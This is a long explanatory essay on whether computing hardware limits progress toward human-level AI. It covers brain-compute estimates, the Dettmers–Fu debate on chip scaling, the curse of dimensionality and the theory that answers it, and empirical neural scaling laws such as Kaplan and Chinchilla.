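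Byrnes replied that if the brain's layout saved so much computation, the brain should get more thinking out of each operation than a compact language model does. By his rough estimate, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, got about ten times more thinking per operation than the brain's language areas. Neither man could measure how much thinking was done, so the exchange did not settle how far knowledge can be compressed without slowing its use. Byrnes's estimate of the computing speed needed for human-level intelligence was unusually low. The median of 108 forecasts on the website Metaculus was 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 3,000 times higher, although that question asked about a less demanding kind of human-level machine.

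They disagree about how many cards a machine needs, but neither thinks conventional chips are inadequate. Byrnes also expects electricity to matter little. A chip that used a thousand times as much power as a brain would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs about $2 an hour. He thinks the missing piece is the method. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that a new kind of AI, unlike language models, might need at most about 30 person-years of further research to go from seeming irrelevant to surpassing people.

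### Dettmers and Fu on the limits of chips

Dettmers, whose research helped to make AI run on low-precision numbers, believes that computers are running into physical limits. In 2015 he estimated that the brain performs about 10²¹ operations per second. His December 2025 essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do everything people can, including physical work. He argues that steady improvement in any field takes exponentially growing resources. Graphics processors improved exponentially for years, so AI companies could improve their systems steadily while their costs also rose steadily. Once the chips stop improving, costs will have to grow exponentially to sustain that progress.

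He believes this has already happened. He thinks performance per dollar peaked in about 2018, and that later gains came from features that designers can add only once, such as Tensor Cores (circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers), faster memory, and the moves from 16-bit to 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. His research on number formats suggests that any change beyond 4-bit numbers will save memory but reduce speed, or the reverse. Better connections between the chips in a rack still help, but he expects those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027. He concluded that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

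Dettmers compares this with the limits on brains. A pregnant woman has to feed two brains, and he argues that her gut could not supply enough energy if human brains were any larger. The comparison partly works against him, because a company can connect a data centre to a power station, while a brain is limited to the energy its owner can digest. His conclusion about AGI also depends on robotics, because he argues that the data needed to teach robots physical work is too expensive to collect.

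Dan Fu, who works on software efficiency at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that companies waste most of the computing capacity they already have. Large training runs use only about 20% of the operations their chips could perform, and running a trained model often uses less than 10%. He also argues that current models don't yet reflect what the newest hardware can do, because companies trained them on older chips, before clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest ones were ready.

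The 20% figure is accurate if measured against the chips' peak speed with 8-bit numbers. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, quotes Meta's announcement that the chips training its largest Llama 4 model averaged 3.9×10¹⁴ operations per second. An H100 can perform 2×10¹⁵ per second with 8-bit numbers, which Meta was using, so the chips reached 20% of that peak. They reached 39% of the 16-bit peak. Even perfect use would have made the chips only five times faster. Training compute has recently grown about fivefold a year, so eliminating this waste would provide about one year's growth, after which Dettmers's problem would return.

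Better software can also reduce the number of operations and the amount of data moved. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, describes a system at Meta in which AI writes kernels, the small programs that tell a chip how to carry out each step. Its kernels made individual tasks between 1.25 and 17 times faster on existing hardware. They also passed all 250 problems in the KernelBench test. When that test was new, in February 2025, the best model solved 4% of one of its hardest sets. In Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI's Real 100x*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel says that designing the model, kernels and chip to fit one another can turn many twofold gains into a hundredfold one. He cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which designed parts of its model to suit a particular generation of Nvidia chips. The largest of these gains exceed Fu's fivefold margin, but gains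 on single tasks don't simply multiply, because the steps that nobody has sped up soon take most of the time.

### The forecast after one year

The forecast period has ended only for the shorter version of Dettmers's forecast, which gave scaling one more year. His claim about chips holds up best for gaming cards, whose speed per dollar rose only slowly between 2020 and 2025. It looks wrong for data-centre chips, given Epoch AI's estimate that their speed per dollar grows 49% a year.

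Dettmers's history of one-off features also doesn't explain why the B200 is 18 times as fast as the V100 with 16-bit numbers, because the V100 already had 16-bit arithmetic, Tensor Cores and high-bandwidth memory in 2017. Much of the speedup comes from the B200 having ten times as many transistors, although they are on two pieces of silicon instead of one. Dettmers may still be right about cost. If the price of a transistor has hardly fallen, as Bajarin estimates, customers are getting much of this speed by paying for more silicon.

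Improvement continued in 2026. In January Nvidia announced Rubin, the successor to the B200's generation. It has 3.5 times the 4-bit training speed and 2.8 times the memory bandwidth, with only 1.6 times as many transistors. Dettmers had named better memory and packaging as exceptions to his claim, but he expected little from them. Nearly tripling the bandwidth is a substantial gain, and it eases the bottleneck he considers most important.

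Companies are also still investing in clusters. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), Dylan Patel and his interviewer expect companies to invest more than $10 trillion in AI by the end of the decade. Larger clusters have not always produced good models. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (2026), by someone who supported the training of a very large model, describes how Microsoft and OpenAI built an enormous supercomputer to train a successor to GPT-4. The resulting model "wasn't very good", and OpenAI withdrew it in July 2025. This supports Dettmers's view that size alone brings diminishing returns, though it is evidence about one training run and not about the chips.

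The models themselves improved quickly. At the start of 2026 the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines, was below 40%. In November Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The newer model used tools, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but they show no sign of a plateau. Dettmers himself reports in *dlab Open Source Week* (2026) that with AI agents, research that used to take a year of engineering and experiments now takes weeks or even days. He doesn't regard this as a step towards AGI, and in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) he and Fu agreed that what matters is how useful AI becomes and how widely people adopt it.

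Scaling therefore continued through the first of his two years, and the second runs until December 2027. The models of 2026 may not even reflect the newest chips. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* explains that a company can't offer a larger model to all its users until it has enough new hardware to run it, so the first new machines are more useful for training.

Dettmers has a stronger case in the longer run. Nesov expects that once a single training system costs about $100 billion, companies will have little room to spend more, and computing power will grow only as fast as chips improve. Chen and colleagues want AI to become 1,000 times more efficient in ten years, which means doubling every year. But from the V100 to the B200, operations per joule doubled only about every three years. The rest of the gain would have to come from stacking memory on top of processors, computing inside the memory,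 and designing models that need fewer operations.

### Expensive or impossible

Later evidence counts against the 2010 claim that real AI could not run on traditional hardware. Language models that converse, write programs and do research run on chips with separate memory and processors. The claim was also weak in principle, because a conventional computer can imitate a digital neuromorphic chip exactly, as IBM's simulator did for TrueNorth. A program that would be intelligent on such a chip would therefore be just as intelligent on a conventional one, though slower or more expensive to run. A machine that takes a month to answer a question is of little use, but extra chips can often make up for the slowness.

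The number of extra chips again depends on the estimate of the brain's computation. The table assumes that a B200 reaches 30% of its 16-bit peak, costs $35,000, lasts four years, and draws 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, and that electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Operations per second needed | B200 chips | Power | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 0.15 | 0.3 kW | $0.18 |
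| 10¹⁵ | 1.5 | 2.7 kW | $1.75 |
| 10¹⁷ | 150 | 270 kW | $175 |
| 10²¹ | 1.5 million | 2.7 GW | $1.75 million |

At 10¹⁵ the machine would cost less than almost any worker, and at 10¹⁷ it would be worth running only for highly paid work. At 10²¹ it would need the output of two or three large power stations, and nobody would build one to replace a single person. Inefficiency comes close to ruling out human-level AI on present chips only at this extreme, and few estimates of the computation needed to match the brain's abilities are that high. Electricity makes up only about 15% of the cost in every row and the chips make up the rest, so a chip that used no energy would barely change the comparison.

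Memory could matter more than speed. If the machine had to store 10¹⁴ bytes, as Cannell's argument implies, it would need about 500 of these chips, costing roughly $600 an hour, no matter how few operations it performed. A company could spread that cost by running many copies of the same mind on the same chips, as long as the copies did not learn different things.

An equation from the computer scientist Tri Dao (2025), in *DSL for GPU Kernels & Automatic Kernel Authoring with LLMs*, separates what chips contribute from what methods contribute:

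intelligence per dollar = intelligence per operation × operations per dollar

The efficiency objection concerns only the last term. Even if operations per dollar stopped rising, better methods could still make machines more capable for the same money. For example, in 2024 Dettmers himself raised a small model's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, from 0% to 24%, largely by correcting mistakes in how the model called its tools.

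The objection is stronger when applied to the idea that Moore's law alone would be enough. Since Dennard scaling ended, chip makers have kept up much of the pace of improvement by specialising their chips for AI and using fewer bits per number, which can't go much below 4.

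## Whether learning in many dimensions defeats raw computing power

The objection from dimensionality is that the number of examples a machine needs grows exponentially with the number of variables in a task, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. The mathematics is sound, but it applies to a machine that must be able to learn any rule. People and useful programs follow a much narrower set of rules, so a learning method that can exploit what those rules have in common may need far fewer examples.

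### Ten points along every axis

A grid with ten points along each axis needs 100 examples to cover two variables and 10ᵈ to cover d variables. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection, are pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, so each picture has 784 variables, one for the brightness of each pixel. A grid for such pictures would need 10⁷⁸⁴ examples.

A grid is a crude way to learn, but no cleverer method avoids the problem entirely. In 1982 the statistician Charles Stone proved how fast the error of the best possible method falls as examples accumulate. The rate depends on the function's smoothness, s, which is roughly the number of derivatives it has. A function with s = 1 may have sharp bends but no sudden jumps. With n noisy examples of a function of d variables, the average squared error falls as

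n^(−2s/(2s + d))

The formula reflects a trade-off between two errors. Suppose the machine divides the space of inputs into small cubes with sides of length h and fits a simple curve to the examples in each cube. The curve misses some of the function's variation inside the cube, which adds a squared error of about h^(2s). Each cube holds about n × h^d examples, and the noise in them adds a squared error of about 1/(n × h^d). Larger cubes increase the first error but reduce the second, because they hold more examples to average out the noise. The total is lowest when the two errors are about equal, at h = n^(−1/(2s + d)). Substituting this into h^(2s) gives Stone's rate.

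With s = 1 and d = 10, the squared error falls as n^(−1/6) and its square root falls as n^(−1/12), so halving the root error takes 2¹², or 4,096, times as many examples. In general it takes 2^(2 + d/s) times as many. For 784 variables and s = 1, the factor is about 4×10²³⁶.

A computer has to process each example at least once. If computing power doubles every two years, Moore's law would take 24 years to supply the computation needed to halve the error with ten variables, and 1,572 years with 784. If real tasks were arbitrary functions of their raw inputs, no realistic number of doublings would be enough, and nobody could collect the examples anyway. Yet small neural networks learn to read MNIST digits with more than 99% accuracy from 60,000 examples. Reading digits is evidently far easier to learn than an arbitrary function of 784 variables, and theorists have proposed several explanations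 for why such tasks are easier.

### Functions without much fine detail

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, studied networks with a single layer of n nodes, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through an S-shaped curve. He proved that for a certain class of functions such a network can reach a squared error proportional to 1/n, however many inputs there are. Methods that add up n fixed shapes, and adjust only the amount of each, cannot in general reduce the squared error faster than n^(−2/d), where d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, cutting the squared error to a tenth takes ten times as many nodes but 100,000 times as many fixed shapes. The network does better because its nodes can adapt their shapes and directions to the function.

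Everything depends on which functions belong to the class. Almost any function is a sum of waves of different frequencies. Barron multiplied the strength of each wave by its frequency and added up the products. The total, C, has to be finite, and the error grows with it, so the theorem is useful only for functions without much fine detail. In *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, he extended the analysis to learning from N examples and found that the squared error is at most of the order of

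C × √((d/N) × log N)

Here the number of variables, d, multiplies the error and no longer appears in an exponent. If we ignore the logarithm, halving the root error takes about 16 times as many examples for any d.

Barron's condition is stricter than it looks, because C can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Having slightly more than d/2 derivatives is enough to make C finite. But Stone's formula with s = d/2 already gives a factor of 16, so Barron's theorem adds little for functions that are this smooth in every direction. It adds more for functions that vary sharply in only a few directions, such as one that depends on a single weighted sum of its inputs. Nobody has shown that recognising a face or following an argument is a function of this kind.

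### Rules made of small parts

Some rules can be described briefly even though their answers change often as the input changes. In 2007 Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of deep learning, used such rules to argue for networks with many layers. A standard example is deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. Changing any digit reverses the answer, so the strings most similar to a given one all have the opposite answer. A method that relies on similar examples therefore needs examples of a large share of all possible strings. Yet a program can solve the task by reading one digit at a time and storing only whether the count so far is even. A network with many layers can represent these steps in sequence.

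Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, worked out how much this can save. They considered functions such as

f = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈)))

This function has eight inputs but consists of seven small functions with two inputs each. Let n be the number of inputs, m the smoothness and ε the largest error allowed. A network with one hidden layer needs on the order of ε^(−n/m) units to approximate an arbitrary function of n inputs. A deep network with the same structure as the function above needs about (n − 1) × ε^(−2/m). For eight inputs, m = 1 and an error of 0.1, the network with one hidden layer needs 100 million units and the deep network needs 700, leaving out constant factors. The curse of dimensionality still applies to each small function, but each has only two dimensions.

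The figure of 100 million is for the hardest functions of eight variables. Poggio and colleagues thought it natural to expect shallow networks to have similar trouble with functions made of small parts, but they could cite proofs only for particular examples. The deep network can have extra connections, as long as it has the ones the function needs. They used this result to explain the success of convolutional networks, which process an image in small patches. They thought the main advantage came from looking at a few neighbouring inputs at a time, and that reusing the same detector across the whole image mattered less.

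Such structure also reduces the number of examples needed. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proves that how fast a deep network's error falls as data is added can depend on the largest number of inputs to any one part of the function, instead of the number of inputs to the whole function. With 2 in place of 10 in Stone's formula, halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of 4,096 times as much.

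This kind of structure is very common. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, prove that every function a computer can calculate efficiently consists of a manageable number of parts with only a few inputs each. A calculation is efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of inputs. They prove this by translating the program into a circuit of simple logic gates. If any practical program could do what a person does, a deep network of manageable size could represent the same function.

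### Representing a rule and learning it

A network that represents the right function may exist without any practical way to find its parameters. Danhofer and colleagues rely here on a 1986 result by Oded Goldreich and colleagues. It implies that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse), there are small circuits that no efficient method can learn from examples of their inputs and outputs.

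Encryption shows that a simple process can be hard to learn from examples. A cipher scrambles a message in a short series of simple steps, but a machine that learned to predict its output from examples would have broken the cipher. Adding one bit to the secret key doubles the number of possible keys and hardly changes the computation needed to use the cipher, so longer keys can always offset faster computers. There may be more than enough examples to identify the key in principle, but finding it takes too much computation. Theorems about the number of examples needed usually ignore this obstacle by assuming that training finds the best-fitting network.

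Real tasks must therefore have more structure than a small circuit guarantees. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) proves that convolutional networks can avoid the curse of dimensionality when the answer depends only on small groups of neighbouring variables. But when such a network generates the rule to be learned, even an ideal learner with a matching design cannot learn it efficiently in high dimensions. Real images are much easier to learn, so the paper concludes that they must have regularities that such networks do not describe.

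A rule can be easier to learn when the data show the steps in between. Danhofer and colleagues point out that a machine can learn any efficiently computable function if it gets examples for each of the small parts. In the task with the zeros and ones, for instance, the data could show after every digit whether the count so far is even. The machine then has to learn only one easy rule with two inputs, the previous answer and the next digit, and apply it repeatedly. They suggest that text has this advantage, because each word often depends on only a few earlier ones, and that language models learn better when their training includes written-out reasoning. Some rules contain their own intermediate steps. In staircase functions, a simple part of the rule predicts the answer slightly better than chance, so a network can learn that part and then build on it.

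These findings weaken the dimensionality objection, but they don't support the idea that hardware alone is enough. Someone still has to choose a method that suits the structure of the task and supply data that reveal that structure.

### Data that vary in only a few ways

Another explanation is that the inputs vary in fewer ways than their number of pixels would allow. Photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel arrangements, most of which look like television static. Pictures of one face, for example, vary mainly with the angle of the head, the expression and the light. The intrinsic dimension of data is the number of variables needed to describe how they vary, and mathematicians call the curved surface on which such data lie a manifold.

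*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) used this idea to explain why networks improve so regularly as they get larger. Researchers had found that a network's error falls as N^(−α), where N is its number of parameters and α is a constant called the scaling exponent. A formula like this, fitted to measurements, is called a scaling law. Sharma and Kaplan wanted to predict α.

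Sharma and Kaplan imagined that a network cuts the manifold into small cubes with sides of length h. A manifold of intrinsic dimension d has about h^(−d) cubes, and the network needs a similar number of parameters, N. If the network gave a single answer for each cube, its error would be proportional to h, and its squared error would fall as h², or N^(−2/d). But networks that replace negative sums with zero produce answers made of flat, sloping pieces, which follow a smooth function more closely. Their error is only about h², so their squared error falls as h⁴, or N^(−4/d). Sharma and Kaplan therefore predicted that the exponent α is about 4/d, or larger if the function is unusually simple.

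To test the prediction, they trained student networks to imitate the output of a teacher network, and varied the dimension by giving the teacher between 2 and 19 inputs. They also measured the dimension inside the trained students by comparing each data point's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. In many dimensions these two distances are almost the same. 4/α matched the measured dimension almost exactly. When they added the outputs of two separate teachers, one with three inputs and one with six, 4/α matched the larger teacher's dimension and not the sum. A network can evidently learn independent parts of a function separately, much as Poggio and colleagues' theorem gave reason to hope.

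The prediction also held well for simple classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, though the trends on three other image collections were less clear. It failed for language models. Others had measured an exponent of about 0.076 for these models, which implies a dimension of 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 inside a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The result still fits the weaker claim that α is at least 4/d. The measuring method is unreliable above about 20 dimensions, where it usually gives too low a number, so correcting for that would widen the gap between the two figures. Within a single passage of 1,024 tokens, the dimension was only about 7, so a single number may not be enough to describe how language varies.

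*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), on which both men also worked, extends the argument from the number of parameters to the amount of data. It reports that merging the categories of an image collection into broader ones left the exponent for data unchanged. If networks mainly learned the details of each task, the exponent should have changed. They may instead mostly learn how the images vary, which would help explain why one trained network is useful for many tasks.

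A low intrinsic dimension makes the curse of dimensionality much milder but does not remove it. For image classifiers, other researchers measured an exponent of about 0.5 and an intrinsic dimension of about 8, which fits the formula. At that exponent, halving the error takes four times as many parameters. If all 784 pixels were independent dimensions, it would take 10⁵⁹ times as many. For language models, with an exponent of 0.076, halving the error takes about 9,000 times as many.

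### What determines the exponents

If the data alone determine the exponents, better methods can reduce the computing power needed for learning by a constant factor but cannot change how steeply it rises. Theories from 2026 differ on whether the data alone determine the exponents.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict how a language model's error falls with the amount of text, using only two properties of the text. The statistical connection between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β). Knowing more of the preceding text also makes the next token easier to predict, and the uncertainty that additional context could still remove shrinks as n^(−γ). A sample of P tokens contains random noise of about P^(−1/2). A model can therefore detect connections only up to the distance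 where n^(−β) equals P^(−1/2), which is n = P^(1/(2β)). More text lets the model use more context, and the avoidable part of its error falls as

P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the exponent was 0.141. Both exponents agreed with the learning curves of models they trained from scratch, without adjusting the formula to fit. At these exponents, halving the avoidable error takes about 42 times as much text for the stories and 136 times as much for Wikipedia. But the experiments tested connections across only a few tens of tokens, while leading models take in more than 100,000 at once. The theory also assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever context it can detect. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks to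 fail at this because of the curse of dimensionality, so the learning method still matters.

*Effective Frontiers* (2026) traces the exponent to rare cases. Suppose the kth most common item in the data has a frequency proportional to k^(−a). After n examples, a model has probably seen the n^(1/a) most common items, which have frequencies above 1/n. The rarer items still cause errors, and together they make up about n^(−(a − 1)/a) of the data. In tests with five values of a between 1.3 and 2.1, the measured exponents differed from this prediction by 0.015 on average. A machine that learned this way would improve faster on common situations than on unusual ones.

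However, scaling laws can arise even when the data contain no power law. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained language-model networks to predict random walks through a web of connected points, and the error still followed a scaling law. When they trained networks on increasingly simplified language, down to text in which each token depended only on the one before, the exponents changed steadily, so the data do influence the exponents.

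*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues that the exponents come mostly from the way current language models work. It attributes the exponent for training time to softmax, the formula that turns a model's output into probabilities. As the model becomes more certain of the next token, softmax shrinks the corrections made during training, and the avoidable error falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time. Since models usually see each piece of text only once, the same exponent of 1/3 applies to the amount of text. According to the paper, the exponent for the number of parameters is also 1/3, because models store more concepts than a layer has room for and average the errors of many similar layers. Eight times the text and eight times the parameters would then halve the avoidable error, but would take 64 times the computation.

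Liu and Gore's formula fits three families of language models. For one of them, Chinchilla, two earlier estimates of the exponent for text were 0.28 and 0.37, on either side of 1/3. Liu and Gore present their theory as a hypothesis that needs more testing, and they suggest that Cagnetta and colleagues may be describing an earlier stage of training. Liu and Gore have evidence from larger models, but their prediction is less exacting than that of Cagnetta and colleagues. If Liu and Gore are right, a different design could have better exponents, so progress would not depend only on hardware and data.

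Some tasks do not fit the picture of a manifold. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) examines modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock, on which 9 + 5 = 2. A network can learn the exact rule, and then it does not have to divide the inputs into ever smaller regions. Intrinsic dimension is undefined in this case, yet the usual methods of measuring it still return a plausible number, which is a reason for caution about dimensions measured inside language models. The example also shows that the resources required to learn a precise rule need not follow the same pattern as those required to approximate a smooth function.

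### The price of better image recognition

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) compares a theoretical minimum for computing needs with the record of published systems. With n examples, a statistical model's root-mean-square error falls at best as 1/√n, so making it k times smaller takes at least k² times as many examples. Deep networks also tend to have more parameters than examples, so the number of parameters has to grow with the data. The computation needed for training is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples, so it grows at least as k⁴, and halving the error takes at least 16 times the computation.

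They illustrated the drawback of this flexibility with a simulation in which only 10 of 1,000 possible variables mattered. A model given only those ten needed 15 examples to reach a certain accuracy, while one given all 1,000 needed 1,500. Lasso, a standard technique that favours answers with few variables, reduced this to 175, but the computer still had to process all 1,000 variables. Knowing that a simple structure exists can thus save much more data than computation.

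Thompson and colleagues then collected 1,058 papers on deep learning. On ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, computation had grown as about the ninth power of the improvement (95% confidence interval 7 to 13.9), so halving the error had taken about 500 times the computation. This estimate is also uncertain because the systems differed in their methods, and computation explained only 43% of the differences in performance. Including the systems' dates in the analysis explained another 12%, and suggested that three years of better methods improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in computation. Using a rougher measure of computation, they found a power of 7.7 for answering questions about a text and around 50 for detecting objects in pictures.

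A ninth power takes a lot of computing, but it is far below the power the dimensionality objection implies for arbitrary functions. Combining Stone's formula with the assumption that parameters grow with the data gives a power of 4 + 2d/s, which equals nine when d/s is 2.5. A typical ImageNet system takes in 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or about 150,000 variables, so an arbitrary function with s = 1 would give a power of about 300,000. The comparison is loose, because Stone's formula applies to errors in estimating a number and ImageNet error counts wrong categories, but no reasonable correction would reduce 300,000 to nine.

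In 2020 the best system made errors on 11.5% of the pictures. In *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (2021), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues extrapolated recent progress to an error of 5% by 2025. They calculated that training such a system would take 10²⁸ operations, cost $100 billion and release as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month. A different curve that fitted the past about equally well gave a cost of $10¹⁹. They expected researchers to find more efficient methods or abandon the problem rather than pay such sums.

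The projected cost also assumes that computation rises more steeply than the ninth power. Cutting the error rate from 11.5% to 5% is a 2.3-fold improvement, and 2.3⁹ is about 1,800, but the projection has computation growing 100,000-fold. That implies a power of about 14, which Thompson and colleagues got for ImageNet when they estimated computation from the number of chips, their speed and the training time. With the ninth power, the projected cost would have been about $2 billion.

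Published error rates stayed above the 5% target. Google's CoCa reached 9.0% in 2022, and OmniVec reached 7.6% in 2023. One reason is that nobody used anywhere near the projected amount of computation on image recognition. The largest training runs were for language models, and even Grok 4 took only about a twentieth of the projected 10²⁸ operations.

The improvement that did occur took less computation than the trend implied. CoCa trained for about five days on 2,048 of Google's chips, which could have performed at most 2.4×10²³ operations in that time. Thompson and colleagues had estimated about 10²³ operations for the system with 11.5% error. Under their ninth-power trend, cutting the error from 11.5% to 9.0% should have taken nine times the computation, and under the steeper one about 30 times. CoCa benefited from a better method and billions of labelled or captioned pictures.

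The target may also have been unrealistic. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that about 6% of the labels in ImageNet's standard test set are wrong. A system that recognised every picture correctly would therefore have a measured error of about 6%, and one with a 5% error would have to reproduce some of the labellers' mistakes. Sharma and Kaplan had noted that noise in the data must eventually stop a power law, but Thompson and colleagues extrapolated their curve without allowing for such a limit.

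### How far a fixed budget would go

Cheaper chips had contributed little to the earlier progress on ImageNet. Thompson and colleagues compared AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012, with NASNet-A, a 2018 network with half the error rate. NASNet-A used about 1,000 times as much computation, but better hardware accounted for only a sixfold increase. The rest came from using more processors or running them longer, which cost more money.

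The table shows how long computing power would take to grow enough to halve the error, if that power doubled every two years while budgets and methods stayed the same. The rows use different measures of error, so they are only roughly comparable. The first two rows are based on the number of examples and assume that computation grows at least as fast as that number.

| Case | Growth needed to halve the error | Time |
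|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary function of 784 variables, s = 1 | 4×10²³⁶ | 1,572 years |
| Arbitrary function of 10 variables, s = 1 | 4,096 | 24 years |
| ImageNet, as Thompson and colleagues observed | about 500 | 18 years |
| Language models, according to Liu and Gore | 64 | 12 years |
| Thompson and colleagues' theoretical minimum | 16 | 8 years |

On real tasks, Moore's law alone would take a long but finite time to halve a model's error. The dimensionality objection therefore shows that more computing power reduces error slowly, but not that it is useless. Nobody knows how many halvings a given system needs to reach human-level intelligence, because a model's average error at predicting text does not translate directly into the ability to do a job.

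## Experiments that vary computing power and method separately

Today's leading language models use far more computation than those of 2018, but they also use better methods and better training text. Because all three improved together, it is hard to tell from records of past systems how much each contributed to progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) points out that such records don't show how well GPT-4 would have done with ten times the computation and only the techniques of its day. Finding out requires experiments in which researchers either train one kind of model with different amounts of computation or give different methods the same amount.

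### One method, more computation

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, experimented mainly with transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages. They measured error by the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A model that always gave that token a probability of 1/20 would have a loss of 3.0.

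With plenty of text and the best model size for each budget, the loss fell as

L = (C₀/C)^0.050

where C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant, about 2.7×10²⁸ operations. The shape of the network hardly mattered. For a given number of parameters, the ratio of width to depth could vary 40-fold with little effect on the loss. This is good experimental evidence that more hardware can improve a machine without any new idea.

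The improvement is slow, however. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.050) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation. If computing power doubles every two years, that increase takes 40 years. Training compute has grown much faster than that, mostly because budgets have grown. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year for notable models. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes about ten years.

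The formula cannot hold forever, because it implies that the loss eventually approaches zero and nobody can always predict the next word. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten at some point. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated where. They trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

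L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of the text itself. The other two terms are avoidable, and they shrink as the model gets larger and reads more.

Training takes about C = 6 × N × D operations. If a developer always chooses the best balance of N and D, the avoidable loss falls as C^(−0.154), so halving it takes about 90 times the computation. That increase would take 13 years if computing power doubled every two years, or a little over three years if it grew 4.1-fold a year.

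The 90-fold increase achieves less than the millionfold one because it halves only the avoidable part of the loss. At 5.8×10²³ operations, the formula gives a loss of 1.93, of which only 0.24 is avoidable, so halving that part reduces the total to 1.81. Under the formula, no amount of computation could halve the total, because the loss can't fall below 1.69.

These numbers also depend on the models and the text. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for small transformers. With that exponent, halving the avoidable loss takes about 1,700 times the computation, or 21 to 22 years if computing power doubles every two years. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of Hoffmann and colleagues' data and disputed their fitted values and confidence intervals. It estimated the irreducible loss at about 1.8.

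### The same computation, a better method

Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to use extra computation mainly to train larger models. With ten times the computation, they recommended 5.5 times as many parameters and 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, to about 3.2 times their original size.

They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model, so when they measured the loss partway through a run, the learning rate was still too high and the loss was worse than it would have been in a properly planned shorter run. Gundlach and colleagues add that later researchers attributed the disagreement to the small size of the models and to leaving out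 the parameters that represent individual tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice against Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Using about the same amount of computation, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, over seven percentage points more than Gopher. The two models differed in a few other details, but most of the gain came from dividing the computation differently between model size and training data.

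Researchers express an improvement in method as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much computation the old method would need to match the new method's performance. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula implies that a model with 16 billion parameters, trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, would have matched Gopher's loss with a quarter of the computation, a gain of 4.

The two rules for dividing computation recommend similar models at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues tested, but increasingly different ones at larger budgets. The better rule therefore helps much more on a large computer than on a small one.

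### Taking a transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues tested which inventions had made language models more efficient. They started with a modern transformer of only 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more computation it took to reach a loss of 5.3. At that loss, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 200.

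No single replacement made as much as a twofold difference. The newer way of keeping the numbers inside the network to a manageable size gave a gain of a factor of 1.87. The modern rule for adjusting parameters gave 1.67, a better way of representing each token's position gave 1.44, and a different function inside each layer gave 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

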